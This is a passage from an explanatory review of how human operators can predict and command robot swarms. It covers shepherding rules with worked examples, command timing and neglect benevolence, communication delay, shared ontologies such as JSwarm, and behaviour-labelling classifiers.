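1. If any agent is within 3r_a, or 6 metres, stand still, so as not to scatter the flock.
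2. Otherwise, if the furthest agent is more than f(N) from the centre, **collect**: head for a point behind that agent.
3. Otherwise, **drive**: head for a point behind the whole flock, on the far side from the destination.

*Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* (2023) writes these two points as formulas. If A is the position of the furthest agent, G the flock's centre, T the destination and d the distance to keep behind, then

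collecting point = A + d × (A − G) / |A − G|

driving point = G + d × (G − T) / |G − T|

Each fraction is a direction one unit long. Strömbom and colleagues set d to 2 metres for collecting.

### One step with numbers

Suppose a shepherd drone is guiding 27 robots to the point (0, 0), with distances in metres. The flock's centre is at (60, 80), and the robot furthest from it has strayed to (90, 80), 30 metres to the east. The shepherd is at (90, 110), directly north of the stray.

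Since 27^(2/3) is 9, f(27) = 2 × 9 = 18. The stray is 30 metres out, which is more than 18, so the shepherd must collect it. The collecting point is 2 metres east of the stray, at (92, 80). The shepherd moves 1.5 metres towards it in one time step, to about (90.1, 108.5).

The stray is 30 metres from the shepherd and therefore reacts. Its neighbours are to the west, the shepherd pushes it south, and it was previously heading east. No robot is within 2 metres of it. Leaving out the random term, the sum is

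1.05 × (−1, 0) + 1 × (0, −1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (−0.55, −1)

This sum is 1.14 long. Scaled down to a step of 1 metre, it becomes (−0.48, −0.88), which takes the stray to about (89.5, 79.1). The stray has moved mostly south and is only half a metre nearer to the flock's old centre, because the shepherd has not yet got behind it. An operator who has just read "collecting" on the screen might take this for a failure. Once the shepherd is east of the stray, its push and the pull of the flock will both point west.

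When every robot is within 18 metres of the centre, the shepherd switches to driving. If the centre is still at (60, 80), the direction away from the destination is (0.6, 0.8), and the point 10 metres behind the centre is (66, 88).

### What a shepherd's operator can foresee

The shepherd's current mode is easy to predict because it depends on two distances that a map can show, but its route is harder to predict. Robots drift away from the sides of a moving flock, so the shepherd keeps switching between driving and collecting. This makes it weave from side to side, although no rule tells it to. Strömbom and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite tracking of a working dog and 46 sheep. An operator who knows only that the shepherd "drives the flock to the goal" may think the weaving is an error.

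It is even harder to predict whether the flock will stay together. In simulations, the shepherd always succeeded if each agent was attracted to at least 53 per cent of the group. If the same proportion held for the 200 drones in the flood, each would have to keep track of 106 others, which would be hard with only local sensing. With less attraction, the flock tended to split. Strömbom and colleagues then gave the shepherd a version of the rules that works on nearby agents only, and tried it on 201 agents that each followed 20 neighbours. The shepherd succeeded in 56 of 100 runs, and typically failed by getting stuck between two clusters. They suggested that an instruction to the shepherd could break the deadlock. An operator would be well suited to giving that instruction.

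A shepherd can also get stuck if a guided robot breaks down away from the flock, because the shepherd will keep trying to collect it and never reach the destination, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (Long, Sammut and colleagues, 2020). The review also reports that a shepherd with only a local camera mostly failed with a method based on Strömbom and colleagues' rules, but always succeeded by chasing whichever agent was furthest from the goal. A more recent algorithm, in *Swarm shepherding using bearing-only measurements* (2025), needs only the directions to the agents, not their distances.

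### Steering through a helper robot

A person can pilot the shepherd directly or give it short commands, as a farmer does with a dog. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) compared these options with 24 participants in virtual reality. Participants had 90 seconds per trial to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. The agents followed Reynolds's flocking rules and moved away from the shepherd.

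In one condition, participants steered the helper continuously with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four "motion primitives", short behaviours that the helper carries out by itself: circle the flock to the left, circle it to the right, drive it towards the pen, or stop. The software drew the smallest polygon around the flock and kept the helper outside it while the helper circled or drove the flock. Every participant used both interfaces with a tightly bound flock and with a loose one, and the researchers balanced the order.

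Participants penned about 20 agents on average with the primitives and 10 with the joystick. On a 21-point version of the NASA Task Load Index, their workload averaged 9.7 with the primitives and 11.9 with the joystick. Yadav and colleagues had expected the primitives to help most with the loose flock, but found no significant difference of that kind.

The primitives saved participants the effort of steering and also supplied knowledge of the task, because the helper always had the positions of the pen and every agent, and the correct side of the flock to push from. The scores therefore measure how well the person and software did together, but not whether participants understood the flock better. Yadav and colleagues asked participants afterwards about strategy and difficulty, but didn't test whether they could predict the flock's next movement.

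Preferences were more evenly divided than the scores. Fourteen participants preferred the primitives and ten preferred the joystick, one of whom said they liked to have control at all times. Fourteen of the 24 suggested combining the two, with primitives for ordinary herding and direct steering for difficult moments. Patel and colleagues had proposed much the same combination in 2019. It is most useful when a flock splits, because the "drive" command is then harder to predict. Even one stray can shift the calculated centre, so Yadav and colleagues had to make the software ignore groups of fewer than three agents.

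### Influencing a collective vote

In a hub-based collective, the operator can add support to one option and let the robots continue deciding. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes one operator supervising four collectives of 200 simulated drones. Each collective had to choose the best site within 500 metres, move there and then choose again. The operator could alter the collectives' internal states and lower their autonomy. One version of the software left the final choice entirely to the operator.

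Such a command will predictably increase support for the favoured site, but the final outcome is harder to predict because recruitment multiplies small differences. In the earlier example, an uncommitted robot had a 0.28 chance of joining site A and a 0.12 chance of joining site B. If the operator doubles B's share from 10 to 20 per cent by ordering uncommitted robots to advertise it, the chance of joining B rises to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. This is still below 0.28, so A will keep attracting recruits faster. An operator who sees B's support double may wrongly conclude that B will win.

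Human influence improved decisions in the experiment by Cody and colleagues. With the original algorithm, which favours nearby sites, the operator had to take control of difficult decisions for the team to succeed. The team's success depended less on the operator's behaviour with the corrected algorithm.

### Limiting how far the operator can override the swarm

The simulations by Crandall and colleagues show why an operator should be able to intervene. A swarm of 100 robots ran without human help 30 times in each of ten environments. In one environment, an adequate site lay near the hub, and the best one lay further away among traps and obstacles. Only 3 per cent of the robots committed to the best site, while 68 per cent chose another and 29 per cent got lost in traps.

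Operators can be wrong, distracted or out of contact. If one operator can override everything, the whole swarm depends on that person and loses much of its resistance to failure. Crandall and colleagues therefore recommend shared control, in which the robots treat a human command as one more piece of information.

The prototype limits the operator in three ways. First, each robot has some chance of ignoring an attractor or repellent, so if someone mistakenly draws the drones towards a poor landing site, a few will keep exploring and may still find a better one. Second, attractors and repellents expire after a while, so an absent operator can't leave the swarm stuck. Third, the operator has to wait before placing another.

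These limits make the effect of each command harder to predict. The same attractor may draw many robots one time and few another, and the operator has to remember that its effect will fade. Crandall and colleagues expected the swarm's fault tolerance to fall as the operator's influence rose, and sketched several possible curves for the relationship. They had not measured it, and they planned user studies to evaluate the design.

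### Central or distributed control

An operator who wants predictability might prefer to put one computer in charge of the swarm. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (2026) recommends this for defence, rescue and other high-stakes work. It compares central, decentralised and hybrid designs on efficiency, fault tolerance and adaptability, and on how predictable their decisions are and how well they take human commands. It finds central control best on every measure, provided the system has backup command nodes and a communication network with many alternative routes.

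Central planning plausibly makes a swarm more predictable, since the planner can show the operator its plan before the robots carry it out. But the comparison analyzes designs and does not test what operators can foresee. It also defines a swarm as three or more vehicles under unified command, which leaves out the groups for which distributed control matters most. Backup nodes reduce the danger of a single failure, but the robots must still be able to reach one of them.

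Some of the most successful interfaces described above depend on central computation. In *Fluidic Body*, a host computer receives every robot's position and sends each one a target. Patel and colleagues tracked their robots with ten cameras. Their results show that people can steer a group with simple commands when a computer tracks every robot's position. A swarm that relies on local sensing may follow the same commands less accurately.

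Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, propose a middle way between central and decentralised control, in which robots organise themselves into a tree with one robot, the "brain", at the top. Each robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two groups meet, they try to recruit each other, and if they agree, one brain gives up its role and the groups merge. Robots pass what they sense up the tree and pass targets down it, so the brain can set a direction for the whole group while every robot communicates only with its direct neighbours. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) uses this design as its hybrid option and explains that the group stays in formation because the robots directly below the brain position themselves relative to it and guide the robots below them.

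Lower robots keep some freedom. For example, one can go around a small obstacle before returning to its place. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same mission and the same plan for the group's structure. In one test, robots looking for a way through a wall voted for the larger of two openings, and the first robot to propose that opening became the new brain.

Zhu and colleagues completed five kinds of mission with up to 12 physical robots. In simulation, a group of 65 carried on after two-thirds of its robots had failed. Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always formed the intended structure in time, but groups of 220 to 250 failed to do so in about a fifth of trials.

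Such a hierarchy could give an operator a single robot to query and command, which a flock does not have. In the flood, the operator could send the brain a new search area, and the robots would pass it down the tree. But a different robot can become the brain during a mission, and the group can split into several, each with its own brain, so the operator would need to know which robot currently leads which others. The robots in these experiments ran without a remote control station, so nobody has yet shown that the hierarchy makes a swarm easier for a person to predict.

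## When does a command have the effect the operator expects?

A swarm takes time to settle after each command, because its robots have to adjust to one another as well as to the operator. The same command can therefore work well or badly depending on what the swarm is doing when the command arrives. An order to turn north may move a compact flock north but break up one that is still regrouping after its last turn.

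Researchers usually assume that the longer an operator ignores robots that work independently, the worse the robots perform. They call a robot's ability to cope without attention its neglect tolerance. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced a contrasting idea for swarms called neglect benevolence, in which a swarm reaches the commanded state sooner if the operator waits before giving the command.

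### When waiting is faster

Let x(t) be the swarm's state at time t if the operator does nothing, and T(x) the time the swarm needs to reach the new goal if the command arrives in state x. Waiting for a time w helps when

w + T(x(w)) < T(x(0))

The left side is the wait plus the time the swarm needs afterwards, and the right side is the time the swarm needs if the operator commands it immediately.

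In an invented example, a flock of drones, treated as a single point, is flying towards a school roof 100 metres away. Its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres, so it slows down as it approaches. The operator now wants it at a bridge on the same route, 40 metres before the roof. If the flock counts as having arrived once it is within 1 metre of its target, it takes 10 × ln(d) seconds to reach a target d metres away.

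| Command arrives after (w) | Distance to the bridge at that moment | Time still needed, T(x(w)) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 40.9 s | 40.9 s |
| 5 s | 20.7 m | 30.3 s | 35.3 s |
| 8.9 s | 1 m | 0 s | 8.9 s |
| 20 s | 26.5 m, past the bridge | 32.8 s | 52.8 s |

If the operator redirects the flock at once, it starts at 6 metres per second and is moving very slowly by the time it nears the bridge, whereas if the operator waits, it starts at 10 metres per second and is still flying at about 4 when it reaches the bridge. Real drones can't stop instantly, so the example exaggerates the benefit of waiting. It also shows that waiting too long can be worse than not waiting.

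*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the idea formally and presents an algorithm that calculates the best time for a command. It also proves that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) describes this class as all stable linear time-invariant systems, meaning systems that settle by themselves under fixed, linear rules. The flock in the example is one such system. But a system counts as having neglect benevolence if there is any state in which an immediate command does worse than a later one, so an operator can't use the proof to decide whether to wait in a particular case.

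In Sycara's example of robots changing formation, a command after 10.0 seconds was too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. Some deadlines could be met only by delaying the command. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2017 introduction to the field, Kolling goes further than the proof and attributes neglect benevolence to most swarm systems, including those that gather at a point, spread out or forage.

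### How a badly timed command splits a swarm

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), describes a simulated swarm in which early commands cause problems. Its 40 wheeled robots moved at 0.5 metres per second and could sense neighbours within 4 metres. The operator could stop them, give them a compass heading, or switch on flocking rules that kept them about 1.5 to 3 metres apart. The simulation added a random error to the heading each robot received, to imitate inaccurate direction sensing. Every two seconds, each robot corrected its heading by averaging it with its neighbours' headings.

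Suppose three robots within range of one another receive an order to go north, and set off 30 degrees west, 10 degrees east and 50 degrees east of north. After one round of averaging their headings, all three head 10 degrees east of north. A larger swarm needs more rounds because each robot senses only some of the others, and the robots drift apart during those rounds. Two robots that start 2 metres apart with headings 60 degrees apart can move out of range of each other in four seconds, which allows only two rounds of averaging.

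A new heading command brings the errors back, so the robots must start averaging again. Frequent commands gave operators more control over direction, but left the swarm less connected and split into more pieces. The flocking rules hold the robots together, but switching them on too early makes the robots move to correct their spacing, which makes it harder for their neighbours to estimate their headings.

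Sycara shows a more dramatic split in another swarm. When the operator's command arrived as soon as the goal changed, the swarm divided and only four robots reached the new goal, whereas all the robots reached it when the command came later.

How long the operator must wait also depends on how a command spreads. In a 2014 comparison that Sycara presents, robots either passed on a leader's order explicitly or averaged their neighbours' motion without knowing who the leader was. The illustration shows 20 iterations for the explicit method and 4,000 for averaging. With explicit orders, the swarm also matched the operator's intention more accurately, but it spread out more when the robots made errors.

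In a hub-based collective, a command can have little effect if the operator waits too long to give it. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) describes a simulated honeybee-like swarm with two kinds of beacon. The weaker beacon attracted only robots that were already exploring, and it worked mainly at the beginning because few robots still explore once recruitment is under way. The stronger beacon also sent out some of the robots observing at the hub, and kept some influence until the swarm had decided. An operator who had learned from flocks to wait before giving a command could therefore place the weaker beacon too late.

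### Do operators learn to wait?

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants watched a swarm move from random positions towards one formation and chose when to send it to a second. They tried to minimise the time the swarm took to reach the second formation, and the researchers compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to approximate the best time during the experiment.

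Operators performed better when displays showed the "consensus variables", the quantities on which the robots were reaching agreement. Roundtree and colleagues add that people with such a display approached the best timing faster than people who saw only the robots' positions. Sycara's explanation is that people recognise a group by its common motion, such as a shared heading, but robots that are changing formation give few such cues. The operator has to judge when the path towards the first formation comes closest to a path towards the second, which is not obvious from a moving cloud of dots.

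People can also learn which command to give. In another experiment, participants tried to cover as much of an obstructed area as possible by telling a swarm either to spread out or to gather. Their choices improved from 60 to 80 per cent correct over 50 trials, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Participants in both experiments practiced one kind of task repeatedly, so they could do well by learning a rule of thumb, such as "wait until the dots slow down", without understanding why it works. That rule might fail with a different swarm, so good timing is only indirect evidence of an accurate mental model.

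*Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016) found signs that participants learned to wait in a less tidy task. They had ten minutes to help 25 simulated robots form a single cluster in an arena divided by walls. The robots gathered by themselves, but the walls kept them in separate groups. Participants could connect to only one randomly selected robot at a time and usually could not see the whole arena.

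Three experts waited an average of 43.0 seconds before their first command, three trained participants waited 11.5 seconds, and groups of untrained participants averaged between 3.4 and 11.5 seconds. Experts ended their trials with 76 to 99 per cent of the robots in the largest cluster, compared with 57 to 69 per cent for trained participants and 45 to 59 per cent for untrained participants who couldn't see the whole arena. Those untrained participants did no better than a program that issued random commands. A swarm left alone reached 42 per cent.

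Waiting was probably only part of the experts' advantage. All three came from the team that had developed the system, and they also checked the robots' sensors more and spent less time moving robots than untrained participants. Seeing the swarm's state mattered more than waiting on this task, since untrained people who could see the whole arena gathered 90 per cent of the robots while waiting far less than the experts.

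Software could help with timing too. Nagavalli and colleagues argued in 2014 that people have limited ability to estimate the best moment, and proposed automated aids that calculate it. These aids need a good model of the swarm. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are following the commanded direction and how well they are staying together. In the flood, the screen could use these measurements to mark a flock as "still settling". Li, Nam and colleagues gave software a larger role in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (2018), which presents an algorithm that helps the operator put swarm behaviours in sequence.

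### Commanding a swarm through a delay

Communication delay makes commands harder to time because the operator sees an outdated view of the swarm and the command arrives late. If messages take 10 seconds each way, a command reaches the swarm 20 seconds after the moment the operator was seeing when they sent it.

In the bridge example, the operator would see the flock set off 10 seconds late. A command sent immediately would arrive 20 seconds after the flock set off, when the flock had already passed the bridge, and the total time would be 52.8 seconds instead of 8.9. For the command to arrive at the best moment, the operator would have had to send it 1.1 seconds before the flock set off.

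Walker and colleagues used a delay of this length in their experiment with the 40 robots. After ten minutes' training, 21 people searched for 40 hidden targets in an open area 100 metres square. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so splitting the swarm made the search harder. Each participant worked under three conditions, in random order: no delay, the delay, and the delay plus a display that forecast the robots' positions.

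| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich areas (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity (higher means better connected) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced coverage and the number of targets found, but it also made the swarm better connected. Operators waited to see the result of one heading command before giving the next, which gave the robots more time to agree. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence. It is good evidence that waiting helps hold a swarm together, but not that waiting improves the search, because operators without the delay found the most targets and had the least connected swarms. It also doesn't show that operators had learned to wait, since the delay itself gave them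 a reason to.

Operators were less patient with the flocking rules. In the delayed condition without a forecast, they waited more than 20 seconds to switch these rules on after only 27 per cent of heading commands, so they often acted before they could see what the heading command had done.

Operators who used the flocking rules after most heading commands had better connected swarms but larger errors in direction. Those who used the rules least covered less ground with enough robots to detect a target, but 74 per cent of their heading commands ended in agreement among the robots. The two groups found similar numbers of targets. The best time for a command therefore depends partly on whether the operator cares more about direction or about keeping the swarm together.

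### Forecasting 20 seconds ahead

The forecast display drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot, where it would be in 20 seconds if it kept its heading and speed. This was 10 metres ahead of the position on the screen. If a command was already on its way, the forecast stopped when that command would take effect. For example, if the operator had sent a command 3 seconds earlier, the shadows showed only the next 17 seconds of movement.

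With the delay and the forecast, operators found on average one target fewer than without the delay. The difference was not significant, but with only 21 participants, the two conditions may still have differed. Based on the averages, the forecast recovered about two-thirds of the targets and half of the coverage lost to the delay.

The display showed operators where the robots would probably be when a command arrived, but not what the command would do to them. An operator could read the display correctly and still split the swarm by ordering a turn too soon. Nagavalli and colleagues (2015) treat understanding the swarm's state and predicting the effect of a command as separate abilities.

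Straight-line forecasts also leave out the robots' influence on one another. If a robot turns by 60 degrees halfway through the 20 seconds because it is averaging its heading with its neighbours', it ends up 5 metres from its shadow, which is further than it can sense. The forecast is therefore least reliable just after a command takes effect, when the operator most needs to know whether it worked. Simulating the local rules would help if the simulation also had realistic errors and the right starting positions.

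The surroundings can also make a forecast wrong. Walker and colleagues' robots crossed open ground, where extrapolating a straight line is reasonable. In the flood, the same method could draw a drone's path straight through the church tower, and it would not show that the flock was about to divide around it.

Operators make the same kind of mistake when they rely on an incomplete map. In one simulation by Ashcraft and colleagues, an operator knew where the best site was but not that traps surrounded it, and kept trying to attract robots there. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with the weaker beacon and at least 80 per cent with the stronger one. This supports the proposal by Crandall and colleagues to limit how far an operator can override a swarm, although the limit would also weaken a command based on a correct forecast.

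## Can people and swarms share a vocabulary?

A well-timed command can still fail if the swarm's software defines a word differently from how the operator uses it. The operator might order the drones to patrol the school, meaning that they should fly around it and look for people. *Smart Shepherding* (Abbass and Hunjet, 2021) defines patrolling, in its vocabulary for robot sheepdogs, as preventing a group from leaving an area or keeping it at a fixed distance. Drones that followed this definition might stop the people they were sent to find from leaving.

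Several researchers therefore propose that people and swarms share one formal description of goals, actions, roles and situations. "Collect the stray" would then have a single definition, which the robots' software applies and the operator can look up. A report that a robot is collecting a stray would use the same definition.

### What an ontology contains

Computer scientists call such a description an ontology. It lists kinds of things, called classes, and the relations that can hold between them. Software can use added rules to infer new facts from known ones. The invented example below uses the shepherding model, in which a flock counts as together when every member is within a set distance of the flock's centre.

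| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Classes | Drone; Flock; Stray, which is a kind of Drone |
| Relations | A drone belongs to a flock; a drone is some distance from the flock's centre |
| Rule | A drone that is more than 18 metres from the centre of its flock is a Stray |
| Fact | Drone 17 belongs to flock A and is 30 metres from its centre |
| Inference | Drone 17 is a Stray |

A second rule might allow a shepherd to drive a flock only when the flock has no strays. If the operator asks why flock A isn't moving towards its destination, the software can trace back through the two rules and report that drone 17 is a stray. This helps only if the operator knows the definition of a stray. An operator who doesn't know about the 18-metre limit may see drone 17 fairly close to the others on the map and conclude that the report is wrong.

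Abbass and Hunjet's ontology is much larger and has several layers. The lowest contains the actions of a single robot. For example, "seeking" means steering towards a stationary target, "pursuing" means steering towards a moving one, and "offset pursuing" means following a moving target at a distance. The next layer combines actions into tactics. In "singling", a sheepdog robot separates one sheep from the flock. The robot seeks the sheep while it stands still, pursues it when it runs, and changes to offset pursuing near the target area to avoid entering it. Further layers cover what a team can do together, such as merging, moving into a V formation or sweeping an area.

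Abbass and Hunjet argue that people need to know these concepts and their effects to predict how a sheepdog robot will respond to a command. For example, an operator who knows them can order the robot to single out a sheep and expect three stages. The same terms can help people diagnose unwanted behaviour, and software can use them to reword an explanation for users with different expertise.

The two authors had to standardise many of the terms because earlier researchers had used different names for the same thing or left terms undefined. Even "swarm" has no agreed definition. Abbass and Hunjet define it as a team whose members align their actions in space or time through a synchronisation method, such as a shared clock. A drone light show would probably meet this definition, but it fails two of Vega and Nowzari's conditions.

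### Onto4MAT and the case for a standard

*Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) presents a general ontology for teams of people and artificial agents and applies it to a swarm-shepherding scenario. Like *On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming*, it aims to give people and machines a shared understanding. The researchers found little earlier work on this, especially for people working with swarms.

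Because the general layer is separate from the specific one, developers can replace "sheep" and "paddock" with "drone" and "landing site" without rebuilding the whole ontology. A general statement, such as "an agent performs an action to reach a goal", applies to both herding sheep and searching a flooded town.

The ontology also has to describe the situation in which a command applies. In shepherding, this can include the characteristics of the shepherd, the agents it guides and the surroundings, as well as the user's priorities. In the flood, the shepherd drone might be low on battery, with some slow drones in its flock and a church tower in the way, and the operator might care more about speed than about keeping the flock together. If any of these changed, "Drive the flock to the bridge" could call for a different route. The thesis *Context Awareness in Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, 2023)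 used an ontology-guided architecture to help artificial sheepdogs recognise and respond to ambiguous behaviour in mixed swarms.

A shared vocabulary is less useful if each manufacturer defines the terms differently. Two makes of drone might both report "searching" when one is flying a search pattern and the other is hovering with its camera on. The engineering association IEEE has a standard ontology for autonomous robots, IEEE 1872.2-2021. *The need for the multiple robots ontology* (Olivares-Alarcos, Pignaton de Freitas and colleagues) considers the standard a useful foundation but argues that groups of collaborating robots need more.

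### How three verbs become movement

An ontology defines terms, but operators and robots also need a way to combine them into sentences. *JSwarm* (2022) proposes a small language for this, inspired by Jingulu, the language of the Jingili people in Australia's Northern Territory. Jingulu has only three main verbs: do, go and come. They are called light verbs because they carry little meaning by themselves. Speakers supply the rest by attaching a root. For example, "looking at us" combines "do" with the root for seeing, because looking requires no movement, and "bringing" combines "come" with the root for having.

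These verbs suit robots that move by attraction and repulsion. In JSwarm, "come" generally stands for attraction to something, "go" for repulsion from it, and "do" for staying in place. A second word, such as "collecting", "driving" or "escaping", corresponds to the Jingulu root. An ontology could define these second words, so developers could adapt the language to a new task by changing the ontology without changing the grammar.

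JSwarm has separate kinds of sentence for intentions, states and behaviours. A behaviour sentence can include places and times, as in this command to a sheepdog robot:

`Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

In each bracket, the last two numbers are a delay and a duration in seconds, and "NULL" means that the sentence gives no place. The robot should set off at once, reach the point (40, 40) within 30 seconds and then spend 20 seconds collecting sheep 5. Suppose that it starts at (10, 0), with distances in metres. The software could carry out the command as follows:

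1. It reads the subject, "Dog1", and selects that robot.
2. It turns "come" into an attraction to (40, 40). This point is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the robot, so it is 50 metres away in the direction (0.6, 0.8).
3. It divides 50 metres by 30 seconds, which gives a speed of about 1.67 metres per second and a velocity of (1.0, 1.33).
4. When the robot arrives, it starts the collecting behaviour for sheep 5 and stops it after 20 seconds.

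If the robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, it will arrive about three seconds late. The sentence is still correct JSwarm, so an operator can't tell from the grammar whether the robot can carry out the command.

A robot may also act on several sentences at once, because the shepherding model adds up all the influences on it. Suppose a sheep is standing just east of the robot. The rule "go away from nearby sheep" then pushes the robot west. If this push has half the weight of the attraction, the sum is

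(0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (−1, 0) = (0.1, 0.8)

and the robot heads almost due north instead of north-east. An operator who had read only the "come" sentence might think that the robot was disobeying.

Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet wanted JSwarm to be free of the ambiguity of ordinary language, but some remains in their English explanations. For one sheep, they explain the 30 seconds after "come" as the deadline for arriving, but for a dog, their wording could also mean the deadline for setting off.

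They demonstrated the language with a log in which a sheepdog collects a stray and then drives the flock. The log appears to contain a mistake. The centre of the flock is at (50, 50), and the dog reports going to a driving point at (75, 75) and then driving the flock towards the goal at (100, 100). But a dog at (75, 75) would stand between the flock and the goal, and would push the flock away from it. Every sentence in the log is easy to read, but to notice the problem the reader has to know that a shepherd drives a flock from behind, which is part of a mental model of shepherding and not of the vocabulary.

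### How software chooses a label

Before a robot can report a stray, its software has to recognise one. In the shepherding model, this takes only a single distance, but other terms need more evidence. In *Swarm Analytics*, Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022) tried to produce labels from positions alone, since almost all simple swarm robots already rely on positions. Their software first turns positions into quantities such as speed, heading and distance from the flock. From these it calculates "information markers", measures over a period of time that help to reveal a behaviour. It then passes the markers to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which label goes with which values.

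The researchers simulated flocks of 20 agents and one shepherd. They created seven types of agent by changing the weights in Strömbom and colleagues' model and the agents' speed, and gave each type a name. Four of them were:

| Name | Attraction to the flock | Repulsion from the shepherd | Speed compared with the shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Scout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
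| Nomad | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Unwilling | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Names like these are easy to remember, but they can mislead. An operator might expect an "unwilling" agent to resist the shepherd, although it reacts to the shepherd exactly as strongly as a classic agent does. The unwilling agent is slower and keeps less distance from its neighbours, while the scout reacts weakly to the shepherd.

At best, the classifier identified the type of agent correctly in 88.7 per cent of cases and the kind of flock, out of 11, in 83.3 per cent. With the same accuracy on a swarm of 200 drones, it would mislabel the type of about 23 drones at any time. Labels for rare types would be less reliable. If only 10 of the 200 drones were scouts and the classifier's errors were spread evenly over the other types, it would label about nine scouts correctly and also label three or four other drones as scouts. Nearly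 three in ten of the "scouts" on the operator's screen would therefore be something else.

The reported accuracy is probably too high. Hepworth and colleagues calculated the markers over short stretches of each simulation, and in the most accurate version each stretch shared three-quarters of its data with the next. They shuffled the stretches and divided them into training and test sets, so much of the test data probably also appeared in the training data. When neighbouring stretches of the same length shared only a quarter of their data, accuracy in identifying the kind of flock fell from 83.3 to 57.3 per cent. Less overlap also leaves fewer training examples, but they found no significant benefit from adding more data.

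Faulty inputs also cause wrong labels. In a version with 23 markers, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, fell from 81.0 to 47.7 when one marker was replaced with its average value. That marker measured how much an agent's distances varied. Unless the display also shows how certain each label is, "scout" or "nomad" would look as reliable to the operator after such a fault as before it.

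The markers can also pick out agents for an observer to watch. The researchers ranked agents by their share of the flock's interactions and selected the smallest group that accounted for half of the interactions. On average, an agent belonged to this group about 40 per cent of the time, so around 8 of the 20 agents needed attention at once. The same proportion of a 200-drone swarm would be 80 drones, which is far too many for one person to follow.

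### Acting on a label

A shepherd robot can use these labels to choose its tactics. In *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms*, Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022) combined five ways of collecting with five ways of driving. For instance, the shepherd could begin driving when only half of the flock was together, or collect the agent furthest from the goal first. They ran each of the 25 combinations 30 times with each of the 11 kinds of flock, 8,250 runs in all, to find which worked best for each kind.

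They then compared a shepherd that recognised the flock and chose its tactics accordingly with one that did neither. Overall, the first succeeded in 74 per cent of runs and the second in 64 per cent. The difference varied widely between flocks, though each flock was tested in only ten runs per shepherd. With a mixture of four types, recognition raised the number of successes from three to ten. With a flock of only "unwilling" agents, it lowered the number from six to two, although in earlier runs one combination had worked 97 per cent of the time with such a flock.

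The researchers left the effect of wrong labels for future work, so the cause of this failure is unclear. The software may have misidentified the flock, or it may have identified the flock correctly but used a poor tactic. An operator would need to know which happened to decide whether to correct the label or the tactic.

"Success" had a technical meaning in these runs too: the centre of the flock had come close enough to the goal. In the successful runs with the mixed flock, an average of 9.5 of the 20 agents were separated from the main cluster, by the researchers' measure. In an extreme case, if half of the drones were 100 metres west of a bridge and half were 100 metres east, their centre would be exactly on the bridge. An operator who read "flock at the bridge" would probably picture the drones gathered there.

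### Describing robots by temperament

Information markers describe what robots are doing. A proposal from 2026 would give operators words for how robots tend to behave before a mission begins. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, borrows five dimensions from research on consistent differences between individual animals, and gives each robot a value between 0 and 1 on each:

- **Boldness:** how much known danger the robot accepts for a possible reward.
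- **Exploration:** how strongly it prefers unfamiliar areas to familiar ones.
- **Activity:** how much energy it spends, for example by moving fast.
- **Aggressiveness:** how far it insists on right of way, or on access to a charging station.
- **Sociability:** how strongly it tends to stay near other robots.

Hunt argues that such values would help people supervise robots whose controllers are too complex to inspect. An operator who reads "boldness = 0.2" would know in advance that the robot will tend to avoid danger, and could raise the value if survivors were likely to be inside a damaged building. This claim about predictability is plausible for one robot's general tendencies. Hunt supports it with argument and earlier research but reports no experiment of his own.

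The same boldness value can mean different things in different robots. In one of Hunt's examples, boldness determines the level of radiation a robot may enter, but in another controller it could be a weight in the robot's planning. Two robots with a boldness of 0.2 may therefore take different risks. "Aggressiveness" could also be misunderstood, since it refers to competing for resources, not attacking anyone.

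The value may also change during a mission. Hunt describes this with the formula

τ(c) = τ₀ + β(c − c̄)

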